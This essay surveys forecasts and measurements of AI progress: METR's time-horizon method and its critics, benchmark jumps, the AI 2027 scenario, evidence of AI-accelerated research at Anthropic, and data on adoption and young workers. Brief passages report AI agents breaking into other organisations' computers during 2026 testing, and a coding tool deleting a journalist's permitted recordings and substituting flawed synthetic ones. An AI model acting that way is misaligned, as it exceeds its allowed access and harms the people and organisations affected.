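Aschenbrenner used OpenAI's models to translate effective compute into ability. In four years they had gone from GPT-2, which he compared to a preschooler, to GPT-4, which he compared to a smart high-school student. He projected that effective compute would grow by another three to six orders of magnitude by 2027, and he expected this to produce another jump of that size, to systems that could do the work of an expert, including AI research. He therefore called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

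He also expected gains from what he called unhobbling, which means letting a model use abilities it already has, for example by giving it tools or more time to think. His table, reproduced in floatdownstream's *Tracking AI Progress*, measures thinking time in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. It compares a model that could make good use of hundreds of tokens to a person working for a few minutes, 100,000 tokens to a week of work, and millions to several months. The comparison holds only if the model keeps making progress as it thinks, and he had no measurements to show that it would.

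Aschenbrenner improved on Moravec by including gains from software and using real models instead of estimates of the brain's computing power. But he had only one interval to extrapolate from. The next 10,000-fold increase in effective compute may not produce as large a step as the last one, and no scale of ability runs from preschoolers through high-school students to AI researchers in equal steps. His range of three to six orders of magnitude covers a thousandfold difference in effective compute. He acknowledged that companies might run short of training data and would then need new algorithms.

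Aschenbrenner advised people who kept being surprised by AI to "just start counting the OOMs" (orders of magnitude). He wrote that the few who had done so had once seemed crazy but had correctly predicted the advances of recent years.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Nobody could chart AI ability over many years because no test stayed useful for long enough. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that new models soon get nearly everything right on a benchmark, and researchers then write a harder one whose scores cannot be compared with the old ones. No single test was both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for the models of 2025.

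METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) solved this by measuring every task in the same unit, the time a skilled person needs to do it. The method has five steps:

1. METR assembles self-contained tasks that a computer can mark, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The suite it introduced in January 2026 had 228 tasks, and the shortest took a person a few seconds.
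2. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock, usually about four of them per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it has no valid timing and uses an expert's estimate.
3. The AI system attempts every task several times.
4. METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, then log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t, where α reflects how capable the system is and β how quickly longer tasks defeat it.
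5. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half.

For example, suppose a system has a time horizon of one hour and β is 0.6. The curve then gives it a 65% chance of completing a half-hour task, a 35% chance for a two-hour task and a 23% chance for a four-hour task. Its chance is 80% or higher only for tasks of about 12 minutes or less, so its 80% time horizon is about a fifth of its 50% time horizon.

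The fit makes sense because the time a task takes humans is a good predictor of whether an AI system will complete it. METR's first announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), suggested that AI systems fail on long tasks more because they struggle to string many actions together than because they lack the skill for any one step. Toby Ord built a simple model on a similar idea in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If a system has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, its success rate follows the same pattern as radioactive decay, halving each time the task grows by the system's 50% horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is then about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. A system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would be 99% reliable only on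 tasks of about 14 minutes or less.

The measure refers to how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as the time an AI system can work alone. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that systems usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

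### Seven months, four months or 89 days

The first five figures below are from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the last is METR's lower limit.

| AI system | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
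| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |

In its 2025 paper, METR found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026 it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024 (METR 2026). Most later estimates, including those by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, are close to four months.

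These doubling times differ mainly because they cover different years. The horizons in the table doubled about every six months from GPT-4 to o1, and every three and a half months from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6. But the second figure depends heavily on the Opus 4.6 measurement, which David Rein of METR called "extremely noisy". Lee points out that METR's 95% interval for that model ran from 5 hours to 66. At 5 hours, the doubling time since o1 would be nearly five months, and at 66 hours it would be about two.

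Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight line in log₂ t with a flexible curve and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. A small improvement can therefore take a model from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, while going from 30 minutes to five hours, also a tenfold increase, takes a much larger improvement. This suggests that the rise from GPT-4 to o1 looks more impressive on METR's chart than it was. The later rise was harder to achieve, so correcting for this effect would, if anything, make progress since 2024 look more accelerated.

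The doubling time matters a great deal in forecasts. A working month is about 167 hours, or 10.4 times 16 hours, which takes 3.4 doublings. If we start from March 2026, when METR tested Claude Mythos Preview, the results are:

| Doubling time | Months to a 167-hour horizon | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 | January 2027 |
| 4 months | 14 | May 2027 |
| 7 months | 24 | March 2028 |

In July 2025, Infobae's *La revolución de los modelos de lenguaje pone a prueba los límites* reported that AI would be able to complete month-long tasks by 2030 if METR's trend continued, with task length doubling every seven months. Even that slower rate now gives an earlier date, because the length of task AI can already complete has grown faster than expected.

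The starting point is uncertain, because METR says its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it had in early 2026. To place a system on the scale, METR needs both tasks that the system can do and tasks that it can't. When a system solves most of the hardest tasks, there are too few failures to estimate the upper end of the curve reliably.

METR has since added longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, evaluated public models on work relevant to AI research and concluded that capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful. The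 models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a task whose answers a computer can't check.

### Schrittwieser and his critics

Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher at Anthropic who had earlier helped build DeepMind's game-playing programs, used METR's chart in September 2025 to repeat Kurzweil's complaint about linear thinking. In "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again", he recalled the first weeks of COVID-19, when people still thought a pandemic was remote although they could have predicted its arrival from the case numbers. He thought people were treating AI the same way when they saw a model make mistakes in its code and concluded that AI would never do the job, although a few years earlier no model could have written the program at all.

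Schrittwieser expected models to work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by the middle of 2026, and at least one model to match human experts across many industries before the end of that year. The first prediction came true early on METR's scale, where Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. But METR's figure is for a 50% chance of success on tidy software tasks, and an employer would expect greater reliability on less tidy work.

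His COVID-19 comparison also has a weakness, since American cases soon fell short of the exponential forecast, partly because people stayed at home. The case for expecting the AI trend to continue therefore depends on whether companies can keep supplying the money, chips and ideas that have sustained it.

Some critics reject the chart itself. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises the care METR took over its tasks but objects to using human time to measure their difficulty. One task, writing a program that matches payments across currencies and time zones, took experts an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes. People may need that long because of the many fiddly rules, which may not be hard for a computer in the same way. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR timed too few people, drew them from too narrow a group and gave them unrealistic tasks. Few of the tasks penalize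 mistakes or involve dealing with anyone else.

METR accepts much of the second point. It compares the people it timed to new employees, who take much longer than somebody who knows the project. It has also found that AI systems do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used less detailed data to look at other kinds of work, and found similar exponential trends at very different levels.

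If real work stays ten times as hard as METR's tasks, the forecast dates are only about 13 months later (3.3 doublings at four months each). The objection is much more serious if AI's ability in real work is also growing more slowly.

### Leaps on the tests, a steady line on the index

AI progress on some benchmarks looked sudden in 2025 and 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that a player must work out without instructions, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September.

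The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had meanwhile corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. The corrections may account for some of the rise, since a correct answer is marked wrong if the answer key is wrong.

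Over the same period the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, rose steadily. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. Epoch estimates the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. Its growth had sped up around April 2024, but the index had no jump in 2026 comparable to the one on ARC-AGI-3.

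Scores on a fixed test can jump even when a system's ability improves steadily. Suppose the ability rises by two units a year, and the system's odds of solving a problem depend on how far its ability exceeds the problem's difficulty. The table gives its scores on two tests, one of difficulty 2 and the other of difficulty 8.

| Year | Ability | Score on the easier test | Score on the harder test |
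|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 4 | 88% | 2% |
| 3 | 6 | 98% | 12% |
| 4 | 8 | 99.8% | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | almost 100% | 88% |

Someone who watched only the easier test would see rapid progress for two years and then a halt. The score on the harder test barely changes for two years and then jumps. When a test's problems are all about equally difficult, scores follow a logistic curve, even if the underlying ability has no ceiling. Scores rise more gradually when the problems vary more in difficulty.

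The ARC-AGI-3 scores fit this explanation quite well. If we treat a score as a chance of success, the odds roughly tripled each month, both from March to July and from July to September. That growth is very fast but roughly steady, although the scores seem to accelerate sharply when measured in percentage points, rising by about seven a month in the first period and 24 a month in the second. Companies may have concentrated on this kind of puzzle once the test appeared, and that effort would hardly affect an index based on dozens of benchmarks.

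A model's score also depends on the software used to run it. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. A reader who compared March's score with the higher figure would mistake the effect of different software for six months of progress.

Real progress can also look small near the top of a scale. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (October 2025), Bengio, Clare and Prunkl listed a year's gains. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to 25%. The best score on a set of PhD-level science questions had risen only from 75% to 85%, but that gain removed two fifths of the remaining errors.

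The index and METR's chart agree fairly well. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months. The same progress can therefore appear as a straight line on the index, exponential growth in task length and a sudden jump in the score on a single test.

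None of these scales is clearly the right one. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that measuring how fast AI is improving requires a scale on which each unit always represents the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. No measure of AI has this property. We can say that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than GPT-5, but whether the improvement between them was faster than earlier improvements depends on how we space the scores. Epoch's index can quantify how steady progress has been only after a statistical model is used to set that spacing.

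### AI 2027 and the shrinking doubling time

AI 2027, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, assumes that the time horizon may grow faster than exponentially. In the superexponential version of its forecast, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

This prediction rested on two arguments. The first was that someone who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one, because both require much the same skills, so later doublings should need less additional skill than earlier ones. The second was that AI systems would speed up AI research, as Good had argued.

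If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 40 months in total. A system that started with a horizon of one hour would reach a working year of 2,000 hours after 27 months, compared with 44 months if the doubling time stayed at four months. After 40 months its horizon would be infinite. The forecasters meant that the system could do any task a person could do, however long.

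In June 2025 a pseudonymous critic, titotal, published a long attack on the model on LessWrong. Among other objections, titotal pointed out that the 40 months depend only on the current doubling time and the assumed 10% shrinkage in each successive doubling time, so a system that could manage only four-second tasks would also reach an infinite horizon in 40 months. Measurements of what AI systems can do today, which seem to be the evidence for the forecast, therefore have almost no effect on when the curve becomes infinite. The assumed shrinkage, which nobody had measured, determines the result.

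METR's data did not support it either. For models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which also becomes infinite at a finite date. The doubling time did shorten from seven months to four after 2024, but a single switch to a faster exponential would produce the same change.

AI 2027 described faster progress than occurred in 2025, according to its team's own review in February 2026. The quantities the team could measure had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a development expected after 12 months would take about 18. The team judged most of its qualitative predictions to be on schedule. Task length still grew faster than the old seven-month doubling time implied.

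### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Good's argument requires machines that improve machines, and AI companies now publish figures on how much of that work their systems do. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code its staff added to the company's software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. It also estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026 under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so outsiders can't easily check this estimate.

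When AI writes 80% of a company's code, its research may speed up by less than five times. Suppose an engineer spends half the week writing code and the other half deciding what to write and examining the results. If every useful program needs the same amount of this other work, instant coding would only double the engineer's output. Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to work out how much a rise in code output speeds up research, although some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. People also write programs they would not have bothered with before, so the amount of code can rise much more than research progress does.

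Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, another name for Good's loop.) In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

The private version of that report was less definite. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) writes that its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic, he writes, thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's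 July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR then made its own estimate, for which its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, examined the scores of unreleased models and interviewed the company's researchers. They concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

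The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Some of Anthropic's acceleration may come from catching up with its rivals rather than from faster progress in AI as a whole.

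METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would have contributed 0.8 of the increase and other causes 0.2. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company can also spend more on staff and experiments. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that increased spending and other inputs seemed to explain much of the acceleration. They did not determine AI's share.

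Staff reported far larger gains. In informal polls, those using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR regarded these answers as very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into them and partly because individual gains don't add up to an equal gain for the company. METR (2026) had made a similar criticism of a staff survey in its review of an earlier Anthropic report. METR had also warned that research might accelerate substantially before AI could do all of it, and in October it found that this had happened. Researchers were using models mainly as assistants, and AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.

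Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster, but he accepted that redacting them made METR's work harder to check.

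The finding surprised several people who follow the subject closely. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Mowshowitz thinks the result puts AI research several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, which its own writers had considered too fast in 2025. Anthropic's published estimates had also been rising, from at least 1.5 for one model in September to 1.7 for another. METR's estimate was higher still because it included unreleased models, so people who could see only public models had less reason to expect it.

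In an intelligence explosion, the pace of progress would keep rising. A doubled pace alone is not enough, and METR's comparison of one period with another cannot show whether the pace will continue to rise. The evaluators saw no obstacle that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but they changed their minds about the possible obstacles several times and had little confidence in that conclusion.

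The combined revenue of several companies can grow at an increasing rate even if no single company's growth speeds up. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total increased, the total's growth rate rose towards Anthropic's, as in Hanson's sums of exponentials.

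### Nine minutes at Google

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks all these charts exaggerate what AI can do in practice. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI and Google published data on how often AI systems succeeded at tasks their own staff had given them. By Naam's calculation, the systems succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he had raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. On METR's tests, Claude Mythos Preview had the same success rate on tasks of about four hours.

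Extrapolating METR's chart to the newest models gives horizons 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. AI 2027's forecast is more than 100 times too high by the same comparison. Naam knew such gaps could matter less than they seem, because even a hundredfold difference is only seven doublings. At four months per doubling, OpenAI's 33-fold gap would delay the forecasts by about 20 months.

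He therefore put more weight on the growth rate. Between June and October, the 80% horizon for OpenAI's internal tasks grew far more slowly than METR's trend or AI 2027 predicted. If that continues, the delay will get longer every month, and forecasts based on benchmarks will be wrong about the speed of progress as well as its current level.

Naam's data come from real work, which METR's critics had asked for, but the tasks are not a fixed set. As models improve, researchers are likely to give them vaguer and harder tasks, so the success rate on tasks of a given length could stay flat even while the models got better. To check whether this happened, the companies would have to give old and new models the same sample of real tasks. Four months is also a short period for measuring a trend.

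METR had earlier written in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* that AI might match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade, and that under some economic models, many years of progress would then take a few months. In September 2026, a paper by more than 20 researchers cited tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate research projects of this length by mid-2028. The researchers included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. A three-month project takes about 500 working hours, or five doublings from 16 hours. Counting from March 2026, METR's trend reaches that length in November 2027 if the horizon doubles every four months, and in February 2029 if it doubles every seven.

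## 2025 to 2026: whether society is being caught unprepared

Benchmarks and time horizons measure what machines can do, but the claim is also that society will be unready for them. Ogburn and Toffler had to argue from factory accidents and household appliances. Since 2025 writers have had payroll records and surveys of firms, but they still disagree about whether anything is changing suddenly outside the laboratories.

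### Shumer and the weeks before the pandemic

In February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs a company that makes an AI writing tool, warned people outside the industry that they were about to be surprised. His essay "Something Big Is Happening" had nearly 50 million views on X within days. In *Fortune*'s shortened version, *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) asked readers to remember February 2020, when anyone stockpiling toilet paper seemed to have spent too long on strange parts of the internet. About three weeks later, he wrote, the whole world had changed. He thought AI was at the same stage and would turn out to be much bigger than COVID-19.

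Most of his evidence came from his own work. He described an app in plain English, left his computer for four hours, and came back to a finished program that the AI had written, opened and tested by clicking its buttons. A couple of months earlier, he had still been guiding and correcting the AI. He expected people in law, finance, medicine and other office work to have the same experience within one to five years. He said they hadn't noticed because most people use free versions of AI tools, which he put at over a year behind the paid ones, or remember trying ChatGPT in 2023.

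The pandemic is a poor guide to how fast AI is advancing. American cases doubled about every three days in March 2020, a rate that multiplies them by 128 in three weeks. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, it takes 28 months to grow that much.

AI also spreads by a different mechanism from the virus. Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, objects that the virus was unaffected by human institutions, whereas markets, regulation, procurement and liability all affect how AI spreads. A hospital, for example, has to decide to buy software, and its lawyers and insurers may have to agree. Shumer partly accepted this, writing that the technology would take time to work its way through the economy and that licensing, regulation and institutional inertia would protect some jobs for a while.

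In *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, Marcus complained that Shumer gave no data on reliability and didn't mention that METR's headline figure requires success only half the time. He cited the journalist Kelsey Piper, who found Anthropic's coding tool sometimes perfect and sometimes maddening. It once deleted recordings of English speech sounds that she had permission to use and replaced them with synthetic ones that were all subtly wrong. But Marcus agreed that something had changed in the previous few months. A programmer friend told him that the tools could now sometimes produce the right answer from a description alone. He thought this made them more dangerous, because people would stop checking.

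Personal experience can also be misleading. In an experiment METR published in 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools than without them, but thought the tools had made them about 20% faster. METR has since said that newer tools probably do save time, but it had trouble measuring how much because many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI.

Programming may not be typical of office work either. A computer can test a program immediately, a programmer can usually undo a mistake, and nobody needs a licence to write software. Shumer's evidence from other fields came mostly from the managing partner of a large law firm, who used AI for hours every day and expected it to do most of his work soon.

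The deadline for one of Shumer's forecasts has already passed. He told readers that if AI could "even kind of" do a task, they could be almost certain it would do it near perfectly in six months, which means by August 2026. In Naam's data from Google and OpenAI that autumn, success rates were well below near perfect even on short tasks, though those were not the tasks Shumer had in mind.

Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, a reply that borrowed Shumer's title, agreed that AI now completes complex tasks at record speed but disagreed with him about what people should do. In their view, opening his essay with a pandemic that killed millions was bound to cause fear, and fear pushes legislators to restrict a tool that anyone with a smartphone can use. They wanted tax credits for training workers and laws protecting the right to use AI. Shumer also advised readers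 to use AI, for an hour a day, but he told them to build up savings as well. According to Hindustan Times' *CEO Matt Shumer defends his chilling essay on AI*, he later said that he hadn't meant to scare anyone, and that a very weird new world might or might not be coming.

### Altman's smooth curve

Eight months before Shumer, OpenAI's chief executive described changes just as large but expected people to take them calmly. In "The Gentle Singularity", Altman (2025) wrote that the takeoff had started and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. He expected agents that did real cognitive work in 2025, systems that produced novel insights in 2026 and perhaps useful robots in 2027. He also expected whole classes of jobs to disappear. But he wrote that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes, and that living through the changes would probably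 feel "impressive but manageable".

Altman's first reason was that people quickly get used to marvels. Once AI could write a beautiful paragraph, they began to ask when it would write a beautiful novel. His second was that exponential growth is a smooth curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. He asked readers to compare how the AI of 2025 would have sounded in 2020 with how the years between had actually felt.

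He is right about the curve, for the same reason that Kurzweil's "knee" is not a special point on it. But we can't judge from its shape whether people will cope. Suppose a worker has to relearn a job each time the tools double in ability. If the doubling time stays at four months, the worker relearns the job three times a year, which may be tolerable. If the doubling time keeps shrinking, the worker has to relearn it more and more often. Altman expected something like this when he wrote that AI might let researchers do a decade's work in a year, or in a month. At a decade a month, researchers would do 360 years of work at the old rate while a law took three years to pass.

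People can also get used to a technology without being prepared for it. Americans had been driving for half a century before the government required seat belts in new cars. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz thanked Altman for publishing his views but accused him of trying to convince readers that everything would be fine, when Mowshowitz thought that by default it clearly would not be. Altman did list serious problems, and his calm forecast depends on solving a research problem that nobody has solved. He put solving alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue what people want, before making superintelligence cheap and widely available.

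### Four stages, four speeds

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expected gradual change for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compared AI to electricity and the Internet and argued that its transformative effects would take decades. They divided the path from laboratory to society into four stages.

| Stage | What changes | Example | What limits the speed |
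|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | AI methods and abilities | Large language models | Research |
| Innovation | Products | A code editor with AI built in | Making the model reliable and useful |
| Early adoption | Users' habits | People making simple apps with AI | How fast people learn |
| Adaptation | Firms, professions and laws | Software made for one person | Reorganisation and collective agreement |

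Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, the slides for a talk at a World Bank conference, uses the electrification of factories as a precedent. Power stations opened in the early 1880s, and factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor that drove the same shafts and belts. The large gains, which better motors alone would not have produced, came in the 1920s, after owners had put a small motor on each machine and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

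The last stages account for most of the total time. Suppose the four stages take 1, 2, 7 and 20 years, or 30 in total. If AI research becomes ten times as fast, the first stage takes about five weeks, but the total is still about 29 years. If users and institutions also move twice as fast, the total falls to about 16. The argument therefore depends on whether better AI can speed up the later stages.

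In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better design mostly can't remove the obstacles to benefiting from AI, because they are outside the AI system. Air traffic controllers still use technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the delay is known to be harmful. A lawyer who uses AI to finish three days' work in an hour saves the client money only if the firm changes how it charges. If opposing lawyers use the time they save to file more documents, nobody gains much.

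Their forecast doesn't require AI progress to slow down. When GPT-5 disappointed some users in August 2025, interest in their essay surged, and they told the new readers that they had misunderstood the essay. Likewise, a spectacular new model would not count against the forecast. This makes it difficult to test with benchmarks, but they did make some predictions. When the AI 2027 team asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would be much like 2025.

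They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues reported, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to charity. Donating isn't quite the same as acting against one's interests, but the result makes the prediction look doubtful.

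### Replies to "normal technology"

Several critics accept the slow timetable but reject the word "normal". In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens says Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035. But she argues that a technology can arrive gradually and still change what it means to be human more than any before it. The LessWrong version, *AI is not normal technology*, calls the step from "gradual" to "normal" a non sequitur. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets Narayanan and Kapoor's view as predicting that within a few decades there will be systems much like AGI that can replace people in much of what they do. It objects that nobody would ordinarily call this normal.

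These disputes are partly about a title. According to the guide, "AI as Technology" would have been more accurate but would not have conveyed the contrast with superintelligence. A reviewer in the legal journal Jotwell expects the phrase to catch on, partly because people will misinterpret it constructively. The reviewer adds that laws against hypothetical superintelligence may be premature if the largest effects are decades away, but that this argument doesn't apply to deepfakes, misinformation or lost jobs.

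A more serious objection is that AI could do the adapting. A new company staffed largely by AI would not have to retrain anyone or redesign an old workflow, and it could take customers from firms that were still reorganising. Factory electrification differed in this respect because motors could not plan the new factories. Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that the main question was whether AI would improve itself. They answered that it was not their main question, but they concede in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement. The speedup that METR found at Anthropic is a step towards self-improvement but falls short of it.

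Some risks can arise before adoption. In 2026 AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing broke into other organisations' computers, which surprised the developers. These agents caused harm without any customer having to buy or learn anything, although the guide says that benefits and risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed".

### What firms and users are doing

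The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they have recently used AI in any part of their business. The share that said yes rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed that August. A quantity that doubles every four months would have quadrupled in that time. A straight line through the two readings would reach 50% in early 2031, and a logistic curve would reach it in late 2029. But the survey counts small shops and large employers equally, and it does not distinguish a firm that used a chatbot once from one that reorganised around it.

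Ordinary people have adopted AI faster. OpenAI reported 400 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2025, 800 million that October and 900 million in February 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor warned against reading much into such numbers, because "deployment is not diffusion". They noted that after reaching 100 million users in two months, ChatGPT had taken a year to reach 200 million, which suggested that growth had slowed. But by the time their guide appeared in September 2025, ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, so growth had sped up again.

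Usage figures are better evidence for them. Narayanan's slides report that about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but that it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If the 40% worked average hours, they used it for an average of half an hour to three and a half hours of a 40-hour week. The guide adds that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before they answer, less than 1% of users chose one on any given day. That figure shows slow adoption, but Shumer could cite it too, because it also shows that hardly anyone had seen what the best models could do.

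McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey of companies, found the same gap between adoption and results. Among companies with revenue above $1 billion, the share expanding their use of AI agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year. The share of companies reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%. Many of those agents were new, and companies usually spend money on reorganising before they earn any back, so the unchanged share doesn't show that the agents will never pay off.

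Shumer saw the change first in software. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but raised the number of software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. Programmers had gone through the first three of Narayanan and Kapoor's stages in about three years, but the gain still shrank at every step from writing the code to someone using the program.

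### Young workers

If AI were about to eliminate office jobs suddenly, we would expect to see it first among beginners, who do the most routine work and whose jobs a firm can cut by not hiring. In May 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, forecast that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, or by 2030 at the latest. Shumer repeated this forecast.

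Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford looked for the effect in records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. In their first paper, in August 2025, they compared workers of different ages in jobs more and less exposed to AI. After allowing for anything that affected a whole company equally, such as a bad year for sales, they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. In their August 2026 update, the gap was 19%. They also reported no widespread displacement, and older workers in the same occupations had mostly kept their jobs.

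Their method can't fully separate the effect of AI from everything else that happened. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and technology companies stopped hiring, which hurt young programmers at nearly every firm at about the time ChatGPT appeared. A shock to one occupation across all companies looks much like an effect of AI, although it is a weaker explanation for a gap that is still widening four years later.

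Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard reached a different result in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots said they saved about 3% of their time, but their earnings and hours had not changed, and the data ruled out an average effect larger than 1%. The records ended in 2024, before most firms had AI agents.

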